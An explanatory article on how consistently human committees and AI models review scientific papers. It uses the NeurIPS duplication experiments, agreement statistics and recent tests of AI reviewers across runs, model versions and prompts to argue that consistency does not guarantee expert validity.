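# Consistency and expert validity in AI peer review

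## What consistency means and how much human reviewers disagree

In peer review, specialists assess a scientific paper in their field before a journal or conference publishes it. A journal editor typically sends the submission to two or three referees, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes, based largely on their reports. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work through conferences, which judge thousands of papers at once on a fixed schedule. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences, reviewed papers in 2021. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names read each paper, wrote a report and gave a score from 1 to 10. The authors had a week to reply. The reviewers then discussed the paper among themselves, and an area chair, a senior academic responsible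 for a batch of papers, weighed the reviews and recommended a decision to more senior chairs.

This takes many volunteers. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). Organisers have therefore become interested in AI reviewers. An AI reviewer is a language model, with or without tools such as web search, that reads a paper and writes a review or a score. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up in which software turns the PDF into plain text and gives it to the model with the conference's own rating scale and instructions. The model returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating. The AAAI-26 conference has already used AI reviews, adding a labelled one to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according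 to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026).

AI peer review is appealing partly because human reviewers often contradict each other and a machine might be more consistent. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the kind of consistency.

### Consistency and expert validity

Consistency is the degree to which repeated reviews of a paper produce the same verdict. With an AI reviewer, an editor can run the same model on the paper again (repeat-run consistency) or give the paper to a different model (between-model agreement). With humans, the nearest equivalent is to send the paper to a second person or committee. The disagreement rate is the share of papers on which the two reviewers or committees reach opposite accept-or-reject decisions.

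Expert validity is the degree to which a review's scores or criticisms match what qualified specialists judge to be right and important. A reviewer can easily be consistent without it. One that accepts every paper never contradicts itself, but its decisions don't help an editor choose between papers. Two reviewers who each independently accept 95% of papers at random will disagree on only 9.5% of them (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), which is less than half the disagreement rate of NeurIPS committees, as the figures below show. These examples are relevant to AI review because Żurawicki and colleagues found that the models' ratings varied less than human ratings and leaned towards the positive.

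Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two judges, deals with this problem by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two judges would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but picked papers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The two reviewers drawing lots score 0, despite agreeing on more than 90% of papers. For the reviewer that accepts everything, kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero), which seems appropriate because its verdicts carry no information about any paper.

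A high kappa does not show that a reviewer's decisions are valid, though. A program that accepts papers whose titles have an even number of letters and rejects the others would make the same decisions on every run, so its kappa between runs would be 1. Those decisions would still be unrelated to the quality of the science.

### The ceiling that reliability sets

A little algebra makes the relation exact. Suppose that each paper has a true quality *Q*, and write a reviewer's score as

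score = *Q* + *S* + *E*

*S* is shared error, which all reviewers of one kind make on the same paper, such as when every reviewer in a group overrates a weak paper because it is fluently written. *E* is independent error, which belongs to one reviewer on one occasion, such as a misread table or the effect of a bad mood. Averaging four reviews cuts the variance of *E* to a quarter but leaves *S* unchanged. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same equation to model a scientific literature in which many studies rely on AI. In that model, adding studies shrinks the independent error but not the shared bias.

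What counts as shared depends on who is in the group. When one model reviews a paper ten times, all of its stable quirks are part of *S*. With a panel of different models, some of those quirks become part of *E* instead, but perhaps not many, because Mueller (2026) found in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* that the scoring errors of language models were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

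Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that recurs when the same papers are scored again. If the three parts are uncorrelated, it equals (variance of *Q* + variance of *S*) divided by the total variance, and an editor can estimate it by correlating the two rounds of scores. The validity of scores is their correlation with *Q*, which equals the square root of (variance of *Q* divided by total variance). Because the variance of *Q* cannot be larger than the variance of *Q* plus that of *S*, validity is at most the square root of reliability.

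Psychologists know the same result through the attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to Spearman. The correlation between two measures equals the correlation between their "true scores" multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the second measure is quality itself, with a reliability of 1, and the true scores correlate perfectly, the formula gives the ceiling. The term "true score" can mislead anyone assessing reviewers, because it means the average a measure would settle on over endless repetitions, and that average still contains *S*.

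Validity therefore can't be high when reliability is low, but high reliability doesn't guarantee high validity. The invented numbers below show how much the two can differ.

| | Variance of *Q* | Variance of *S* | Variance of *E* | Reliability | Validity of one review | Validity of the mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who err separately | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
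| Reviewers who err together | 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Both groups make errors of the same overall size, and a single review is equally useful from either, but a consistency test would rate the second group three times as reliable. That reliability would allow the second group a validity of at most about 0.97, but its actual validity is 0.50. An editor who commissions three more reviews gains a good deal from the first group and almost nothing from the second.

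Nobody can observe *Q* in practice, so studies of validity compare an AI reviewer's scores with human scores. Noise in the human scores further lowers the highest correlation the AI reviewer can reach. Even if it measured quality perfectly, its scores would correlate at no more than 0.55 with those of single human reviewers whose reliability is 0.30. A modest correlation may therefore be due to noise in the human scores, and we can't tell without knowing how noisy they are.

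### The NeurIPS experiment of 2014

The program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, set out to measure how much reviewers disagree by having 170 of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, reviewed twice. They split the program committee into two halves, which judged these papers independently. They assigned reviewers to the halves at random, but made some adjustments for area chairs so that each half covered the conference's subjects. The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicated, but the area chairs did, which may have influenced their decisions a little. Before the results came in, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence guessed 20%.

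Four papers dropped out along the way. For the other 166, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report these decisions:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 papers, or 25.9%. If each had independently accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on about 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The review process therefore reduced disagreement by slightly less than a third compared with random selection.

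Kappa gives nearly the same result. The committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74.1%. One accepted 44 papers and the other accepted 43. By chance, both would have accepted 6.9% of the papers and both would have rejected 54.5%, for a total agreement of 61.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33.

Authors tend to care more about what share of accepted papers the other committee rejected. The two committees made 87 acceptances between them, and in 43 of those cases, or 49%, the other committee rejected the paper. Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist, put the figure at 57% the week the results came out, because he assumed that each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers, when the actual rate was about 26%. He reported that most people he spoke to had expected about 30%. The uncertainty is large because the experiment covered only 166 papers, and a rerun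 of the conference might plausibly have kept anywhere from 38% to 64% of the accepted papers. Rejections were much more consistent, and the other committee accepted 17.5% of the rejected papers.

Price also modelled how such a table could arise. In his simplest model, half of the submissions are poor and every committee rejects them, while a coin toss decides the rest. For 166 papers, this predicts about 21 double acceptances, 41 or 42 splits and 104 double rejections, which is very close to the actual results. But he showed that the opposite model, in which every committee accepts the best 7% of papers and luck decides the other 93%, also fits the number of splits. We therefore cannot tell from the table alone whether reviewers are good at recognising bad papers or excellent ones.

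Cortes and Lawrence modelled each review score as the sum of a paper effect, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and a remainder for that reviewer's opinion of that paper. Lawrence's *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* gives the variances of these three parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General harshness or generosity accounts for about 9% of the total. With that removed, the paper effect and the reviewer's opinion contribute almost equally, which is the source of the often-repeated claim that reviewing is "50% subjective".

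That half calls for caution because the paper effect is whatever the reviewers have in common about a paper, which is *Q* plus *S* in the terms used above. If the whole committee shared a preference for a fashionable kind of work, the paper effect would include that preference as if it were merit.

The other half may also be too small. If the model's variances were right, averaging the three reviews that papers typically had should have produced a correlation of around 0.72 between the two committees' average scores. The actual correlation, which Lawrence cites as support, was about 0.55. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee talk to each other and adjust their scores, which makes the scores more alike than independent ones would be. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) raises the same concern about score data from ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference.

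### The NeurIPS experiment of 2021

By 2021, seven years later, NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer and colleagues, that year's program chairs, repeated the experiment with 9,122 submissions and more than 8,000 reviewers. They duplicated a random tenth of the papers, gave each of them two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and randomly split these people between the two copies. This time nobody on the committees knew about the duplication. Submitting authors learned of it just before the first reviews arrived and were told to answer each set separately.

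Of the 882 papers still under review at that point, both committees accepted 99, they split on 203, and both rejected 580. They disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with the 35.1% expected from random choice at the same acceptance rate. Changing committees would have reversed 50.6% of acceptances and 14.9% of rejections. Both percentages count the same 203 papers, but the second is lower because the committees rejected far more papers than they accepted.

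From the published counts, kappa comes to about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. This may slightly overstate agreement, because the 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. A withdrawal removes both copies, so it counts as agreement even though the committees didn't agree on anything. Huang leaves these papers out, which raises the disagreement rate to 26.6% and lowers kappa to about 0.31. Huang also notes that the figure of 50.6% has misled readers because it appears in discussions of both experiments with opposite meanings. For 2014 it is the share of acceptances that the other committee upheld, and for 2021 it is the share that the other committee overturned.

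The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 after the first reviews and at 0.586 after the authors' replies and the discussions, so those later steps brought the committees almost no closer together. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous, so unanimity among three or four reviewers is weaker evidence than it seems to those reviewers.

The two committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. One picked 29 for talks or other special prominence, the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. That is only 8% less disagreement than random selection would give, compared with 35% less for ordinary acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, but that accepting more papers would probably not make decisions much less arbitrary.

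A weakness of the experiment is that some authors put their effort into the copy that looked more likely to succeed. For 50 papers, they replied only on the copy with the higher score. This behaviour may explain why the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the rest. It could also account for some of the measured disagreement.

### What other measurements add

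No conference has published a newer experiment on the same scale, so the later evidence is indirect. Huang fitted a statistical model to 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and simulated second committees for the papers. The estimated disagreement rate is 20–25%, with no robust trend over the nine years. These estimates are probably too low, because when tested against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement and the actual figure was 26.6%.

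The reliability of a single human reviewer is perhaps Huang's most useful number for judging AI reviewers. A correlation of 0.586 between committees of three or four people implies a reliability of about 0.26 to 0.32 for each person. A score's correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so the limit is 0.51 to 0.57 for a single reviewer and about 0.77 for the average of a whole committee. An AI reviewer whose scores barely change from run to run will easily exceed the reliability of a single human reviewer, so we learn little from comparing reliabilities alone.

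Other measures give a similar impression. Żurawicki and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles graded scores and any number of reviewers, for papers from 2021 to 2025. Alpha for human reviewers was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. Bao and colleagues studied 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several sciences and found that two reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

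Journals do not seem to do better, though the evidence is older and more limited. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Of the nine papers that went through review again, eight were rejected, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The paper also cites later work in which clinical neuroscience reviewers agreed barely more often than would be expected by chance.

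### Why reviewers disagree, and which causes are worth removing

Reviewers may disagree because one of them skipped the appendix, didn't know the relevant earlier work, or finds the problem dull. A disagreement rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. An AI reviewer that eliminated all three would have a lower rate, but only the reductions that came from reading more carefully and knowing the earlier work would be welcome.

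To learn why the two committees had split on 203 papers, the 2021 chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked for comments. They received answers about 99 papers, but from both committees about only 18. In 48% of the answers, respondents considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee was right. Their written comments described borderline papers that one committee happened to like a bit more, real disputes over a contribution's value or the seriousness of its limits, and grave problems (close prior work, an incorrect proof, a flawed method) that only one committee had found.

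These percentages do not measure how common each cause is, because someone who stands by a decision may be defending either a considered preference or an oversight. The 7% almost certainly undercounts mistakes, since people rarely overrule themselves, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the chairs who answered were the more diligent ones.

When reviewers disagree because one of them carelessly missed an error in a proof, a tool that catches the error improves both validity and consistency. Correcting for habitual harshness also improves both, because harshness reflects the reviewer rather than the paper. A conference can make this correction with simple statistics, but the gain would be small, since harshness accounted for 9% of the variance in 2014.

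Disagreement that comes from differences in expertise needs more care, because it can reveal a gap in one reviewer's knowledge. Suppose one reviewer knows of an earlier paper with the same result and votes to reject, while a colleague who has not seen it votes to accept. Their disagreement is the only sign the area chair will get that something is wrong. If neither had known of the earlier paper, they would have agreed, and the conference would have accepted a duplicate. Better matching of reviewers to papers or a literature search would address the missing knowledge. Using two reviewers who know exactly the same things would remove the disagreement, but both may well miss the earlier paper. Similarly, two human reviewers can write criticisms that hardly overlap and both be correct.

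Careful, well-informed people can still disagree because they value different things. The best evidence comes from a survey of authors that the 2021 chairs ran alongside the experiment. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed on which of two papers was better about a third of the time. They knew the papers well and were presumably as expert on them as anyone. They seem to have disagreed about what makes a paper good, such as whether a neat theorem that nobody will apply is better than a clumsy method that thousands will use. It is doubtful that a single true quality *Q* exists in such cases, and part of the independent error in the equation is a difference of opinion.

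To test whether time shows which reviewers were right, Cortes and Lawrence collected the citations that the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had practically no relation to later citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the 2014 process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. This fits the first of Price's two accounts, in which reviewers reliably reject the bottom half of papers and decide on the rest essentially at random.

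The near-zero correlation understates how well review scores predict citations, because it covers only accepted papers, most of which had high scores. Any predictor looks weaker when it is tested only on the candidates it helped select. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, on student admissions, quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called this way of judging an examination a "time-honoured fallacy". Scores would look more predictive across all submissions, but that comparison would also be flawed, because appearing at the conference probably earns a paper some citations whatever its merit. Citations also measure attention more than correctness. Even so, a correlation of 0.05 is very low. If the committee had ranked the accepted papers in the same order every time, it would have been far more consistent but, as far as citations can show, hardly any better at identifying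 the papers that mattered.

Some disagreement arises because a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers has to choose among many that are nearly equal. Taking into account area chairs' notes on which decisions could have gone the other way lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. An AI reviewer could break these near-ties the same way every time. Authors might find that less galling than a lottery, but if the papers are about equally good, it wouldn't improve the selection. Any small preference the AI had, such as for a certain topic or style, would also decide near-ties across the whole conference, whereas random tie-breaking favours nobody.

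Some ways of raising consistency do harm. Price notes that hiding authors' names probably lowers agreement, because reviewers who can see the names tend to share a preference for established researchers, but he thinks conferences should hide them anyway. In a 2017 experiment at the WSDM conference, described in *Publishing Without Journals*, reviewers who could see the names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than did reviewers of the same papers who could not see them. This kind of shared bias is pure *S*, and it raises kappa.

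Lawrence concluded from his own experiment that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". The later history of the rejected papers gives this some support. He and Cortes traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared elsewhere, many at conferences of similar standing. Those authors could try again with reviewers who had different blind spots and tastes. Cortes and Lawrence therefore want better reviewing but warn against removing its subjective element.

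## Testing whether AI reviewers are consistent

In both NeurIPS experiments, the two committees came from the same pool of people and followed the same instructions, so a single disagreement rate could describe the result. An AI reviewer's score, however, may change when someone reruns the same model, switches to a newer version or another company's model, or rewords the prompt (the model's written instructions). These effects differ greatly in size, and a reviewer whose scores barely change between runs may give completely different scores between versions.

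### How to run the test

A tester first chooses a fixed set of papers, preferably ones whose decisions are not yet public. Training data can include published decisions, and two models that have memorised the same decision will agree without judging the paper. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) therefore tested twenty current models on submissions to ICLR 2027 that were still under review. Given only the titles of papers from the previous year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. An older version, Opus 4.6, wrote in 11 reviews that it recognised the paper, and it accepted all 11, although about five acceptances would be expected from its record on similar papers.

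The tester then changes one thing at a time:

1. Run one model on every paper several times, in a fresh session each time.
2. Give the same papers and prompt to models from other companies.
3. Give them to older and newer versions of the first model.
4. Return to the first model and reword the prompt.

Each comparison needs its own disagreement rate, reported next to the acceptance rates behind it. If one reviewer accepts a share *a* of the papers and another accepts a share *b*, they must disagree on at least |*a* − *b*| of them, however well they agree about which papers are better. If both pick at random, they will disagree on

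*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

of the papers. With *a* and *b* both at 5%, that is only 9.5%, the same as in the earlier example with 95%. A disagreement rate of 10% could therefore come from two excellent reviewers or from two who draw lots, and only the acceptance rates can tell an editor which is more likely.

The tester should also report how much a paper's score varies between runs, which is the independent error *E*, and how much scores vary between papers. A model can rank papers the same way twice only if its scores vary much more between papers than between runs.

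### One model, run repeatedly

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had six models review each of ten ICLR papers ten times and give an overall rating from 1 to 10. The second column below gives the standard deviation of a paper's rating between runs. The other columns come from a larger part of the study, in which each model reviewed two reworded versions of each of 504 papers, one imitating the English of native speakers and the other that of non-native speakers. No model significantly favoured either version, so comparing the two is a lot like running the model twice. A decision counts as changed if one version scored above 4.5 and the other below.

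| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Average rating | Papers with a changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.5 | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 8.0 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 7.2 | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.85 | 6.2 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 4.7 | 22.0% |

For comparison, in Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 scores, differences in human reviewers' harshness and personal opinion together had a standard deviation of about 1.23 points. Running Gemini 3.5 Flash again therefore seems to change the score about as much as asking a different person. The four most consistent models varied about two fifths as much. However, ten papers is a small sample, and the two rating scales were worded differently.

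Ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 VL have the same spread between runs, but Claude changed its decision on 16% of papers and Qwen on almost none. Claude's average rating is right at the acceptance threshold, so a small change in rating can change the decision. Qwen's average is 3.5 points above the threshold, about seven times the spread between runs. A conference that counted only changed decisions would judge Qwen the most consistent of the six models, even though it evidently accepted nearly everything, including the half of the sample that ICLR had rejected.

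Very strict models can also appear more consistent than they are. Guo ran Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen twice on 24 submissions, and the model changed its verdict on only three of them (12.5%), about half the disagreement rate of the NeurIPS committees. But it accepted only two papers in the first run, and in the second it rejected both and accepted a different one. Kappa is about −0.06, slightly worse than chance. That figure is very uncertain with so few acceptances, but the 87.5% agreement is not evidence that the model picks papers consistently.

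### Compressed scores

A small spread between runs can also mislead when a model gives almost every paper the same score. The clearest case comes from *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), which ran GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, three times on the abstracts of 11,513 papers. A paper's score had an average standard deviation of only 0.227 between runs, but the rankings from separate runs correlated at just 0.363. If we treat that correlation as a rough estimate of reliability, the papers' underlying scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so the differences between papers were about as small as the variation between runs.

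*Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with human reviewers on 400 papers. For ICLR papers, the average human score had a standard deviation of 1.33, compared with 0.83 to 1.11 for the models. For NeurIPS papers there was little difference, and two of the three models' scores were more spread out than the human scores. In 15 of 24 comparisons, a model's scores for accepted and rejected papers did not differ significantly. Human scores differed in every comparison, but this is partly circular because those scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Each comparison covered only 50 papers, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

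Newer models still use only a narrow part of the rating scale. ICLR 2027 uses a scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and the twenty models in Guo's test gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers of the same papers gave a 2 or a 3 in 60 of 72 reviews. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of the 24 submissions a 2. It also reviewed 20 award-winning papers that it did not recognise and gave 16 of them a 1 or a 2. A second run would presumably reproduce most of these ratings, but an editor would learn very little from them.

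Guo recovered some of the lost information by also asking each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than guessing, with an AUC (the chance that an accepted paper outscores a rejected one) of 0.49. Its percentile estimates reached 0.66, so the model was distinguishing between papers to some extent, but its four-point ratings did not reflect this. However, the median percentile was 56.5 for both the award-winning papers and the 24 ordinary submissions.

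### Different models on the same papers

Two models tend to rank the same papers more alike than two people do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 ICLR papers. The correlation between pairs of human reviewers across the whole conference was 0.18. But correlation does not measure differences in overall severity. Two models' scores could correlate perfectly even if one model always scored three points lower and rejected every paper the other accepted.

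AI reviewers can differ greatly in severity. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, review 200 articles under a blinded protocol. The articles had been published in 2026 by 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection. The most lenient model did so for 17.5% of the articles and the harshest for all of them, so those two must have disagreed on at least 82.5%. Because the harshest model gave every article the same verdict, its kappa with any of the others would be 0.

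Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript and had the models review them again. Detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. If a model recommends revision for every sound article, an editor can't use that recommendation to identify a flawed one and would have to find the flaw in the text of the model's report. Hamroun concludes that the models have low specificity (they object to good papers) and low sensitivity (they miss real flaws).

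The evidence for low specificity is weaker than the evidence for low sensitivity, because published articles in good journals can have serious faults and human referees often ask for major revisions to papers that are later published. But neither point explains why four models differed so much about the same 200 articles. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a much larger scale, among models asked whether articles in eight journals published by MDPI contained "clear errors". The choice of model affected the answer far more than the choice of journal did. For the humanities journal, GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for 58% of articles and Gemma 3 27B for 97%.

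Other models tend to be too lenient. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found that AI reviewers gave inflated scores and failed to detect verified errors. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) found that Gemini was generally more generous on 300 ICLR papers than models from two other companies, even towards some papers that ICLR rejected. We therefore can't describe AI reviewers in general as harsh or lenient.

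Reviewers can also agree on a score but make different criticisms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, found surprisingly little correlation between the errors that different models caught. A tester who cares about the content of reviews should therefore compare criticisms as well as scores.

### New versions and reworded prompts

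Even if an editor uses only one company's model, its verdicts may change when the company updates it. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. On Guo's 24 submissions, the first version, Opus 4.6, gave accepting ratings to 82% of the papers it reviewed, and the last, Opus 5.5, to 12%. Human reviewers gave accepting ratings in 31% of their reviews. On a random sample of 183 submissions, the share for Opus fell from 62% to 10%. Google's models showed a similar drop on 60 random submissions, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI's models never accepted more than 29%.

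Running either version of Opus again changed its verdict on just one paper. A tester who looked only at repeat runs would have approved both versions and missed that one accepts about six times as many papers as the other.

Among the 183 submissions, 95 changed from acceptance to rejection with the newer version and none changed in the other direction, which is the least disagreement possible given the two versions' acceptance rates. Kappa is only about 0.13, but on another 57 papers the percentiles from the two versions correlated at 0.73. The versions ranked papers in broadly similar ways, but the newer one applied a much stricter standard for acceptance.

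Part of the change comes from what the versions write about a paper. Guo removed scores and recommendations from the reviews and had each version rate the critiques that both had written. Replacing an older critique with a newer one lowered the share of acceptances by 35 percentage points. The drop was the same when GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating, so it does not depend on models rating their own writing differently. When another model first rewrote both critiques in neutral language, the drop was 24 points. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for the newer version and 12 for the older one. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older one's. If those checks are right, most of the extra weaknesses are real. That would make the newer version a better critic, but a threshold that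 suited the older version would now reject almost every paper.

Rewording the prompt affected acceptance rates less than changing the model version did. None of Guo's changes to the prompt or the surrounding software moved a model's acceptance rate by more than 25 points. Telling the models to accept roughly the top 30% of submissions should have brought the two versions' rates closer together, but it left Opus 5.5 at 12% and raised Opus 4.6 to 92%.

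Prompts can still change the level of the scores substantially. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on 7,083 ICLR submissions. According to Guo's summary, adding the guidance that area chairs receive cut the average gap between model and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation with human scores barely changed, from 0.377 to 0.387. Measuring only the average gap would therefore have made the models look much better, even though they ranked the papers about as well as before.

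### Meta's version of the NeurIPS experiment

Since models agree better about the order of papers than about where to draw the line, a conference could use the order and set the line itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, took this approach. The main subject of their work, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, is a system that revises papers, but an appendix repeats the design of the NeurIPS experiments with language models in place of committees:

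1. A model reviews each paper with a checklist of more than 60 questions. An automated search had chosen the checklist because its scores helped to predict citations.
2. The software draws random pairs of papers. A judge model receives the full text and reviews of both and names the better paper.
3. Glicko-2, a rating system developed for chess, turns the wins and losses into a rating for each paper. This continues until the ratings settle or the judge has made 20,000 comparisons.
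4. The top 25% of papers count as accepted and the rest as rejected.
5. The researchers repeat the process with the same judge or a different one and count the papers on which the decisions differ.

The judges were OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models. Two runs of the same model disagreed less often than the human committees had, as did models from the same company and many pairs from different companies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the AI process gives a more reliable signal than human review.

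They also admit that some pairs of models from different companies did worse than a random baseline, which at this acceptance rate is 37.5% disagreement. Noise can lower agreement to the baseline, but not much further in a test set of about 2,670 papers. If a pair fell more than slightly below the baseline, the two models must have had partly opposite preferences, with one tending to promote papers that the other marked down. Both models could be very stable individually and still give authors contradictory decisions.

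It is unclear how much of the stability comes from the models and how much from the ranking. Zhao and colleagues chose the ranking to control the acceptance rate and to avoid the randomness and bias of asking a model directly for a verdict. Ranking also makes the judge's task easier, since comparing two papers doesn't require deciding how good a paper must be to be accepted.

Fixing the acceptance rate removes all disagreement caused by one model being stricter than another, and Guo found that this disagreement can be large. With their own ratings, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 agreed on 32 of 56 papers, about what chance would produce if each accepted 30%. When Guo took the top 30% of papers by each version's own percentiles, the two versions agreed on an average of 46.5, although neither version's assessment of any paper had changed. Kappa for those selections is about 0.60, well above the 0.33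 or so of the NeurIPS committees. When Guo compared the decisions with the average human score, the new cut-offs were not clearly more accurate.

The ranking also averages many judgements. With 20,000 comparisons, each paper takes part in about 15, whereas a NeurIPS committee typically had three or four reviewers per paper. Averaging *k* judgements raises reliability from *r* to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

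provided that their independent errors are unrelated. For human reviewers with a reliability of 0.30, this gives 0.63 for four reviewers and 0.87 for fifteen. A comparison between two papers contains less information than a full review, so the figures don't transfer exactly. But some of the advantage over human committees surely comes from the number of judgements rather than from who made them. The averaging also can't remove a mistake in the written review, because the judge sees that review every time the paper comes up.

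The mix of papers in the experiment probably put the models at a disadvantage. About half had been accepted by their conferences, partly because NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only with their authors' consent. Applying a 25% cut-off therefore means choosing among good papers, which is where human committees agree least. A fair comparison would use the same papers, acceptance rate and number of judgements per paper for people and models.

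### Is stability an advantage in itself?

Zhao and colleagues call consistency a prerequisite for a fair review system. If two papers are equally good, it seems wrong to accept one and reject the other because they had different reviewers. A single model with a fixed prompt would at least apply the same process to both.

Repeat-run tests use the same paper twice, but fairness mostly concerns how a reviewer treats different papers of equal merit. A model can consistently favour one of two equally good papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that all six models favoured papers with more confident wording, even though the science was the same. Such a reviewer would put a cautious writer at a disadvantage in every submission, whereas a writer who gets unfavourable human reviewers once is unlikely to get them every time. To treat authors fairly, a conference must also use one version of the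 model throughout. If half of the ICLR submissions had gone to Opus 4.6 and half to Opus 5.5, the choice of version would have mattered more than almost anything in the paper.

Consistent reviewing might also save work by discouraging authors from resubmitting a weak paper until they get lucky. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first rejected. If every rejected paper had that chance at each new attempt, three more attempts would get 38% of them accepted. The real chance is close to zero for hopeless papers and much higher for near misses. With a perfectly repeatable reviewer, resubmitting an unchanged paper would not change the decision.

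Actual models only partly achieve this. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected five of Guo's 24 submissions, then accepted two of those five when it reviewed them again. The sample is tiny, but it shows why authors should care about the share of rejections that a new run overturns and not just the overall disagreement rate. Authors could also take a rejected paper to a venue that uses a more lenient model. If the reviewing model is predictable and they can run it themselves, they can keep editing the paper until its score rises, without improving the science. The loss of second chances also hurts good papers that the model misjudges.

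The most convincing advantage is that researchers can measure a stable bias and sometimes correct it. A model can review hundreds of papers in two versions that differ in one respect, without remembering the other version, which a human committee could not do. If a model is too strict, a conference can easily correct for this by lowering its threshold or using percentiles, as Guo's example shows. The correction may not work for later versions of the model. Guo recommends checking thresholds against current human decisions for each new version. A conference can do this by having every new version review the same set of papers with human scores.

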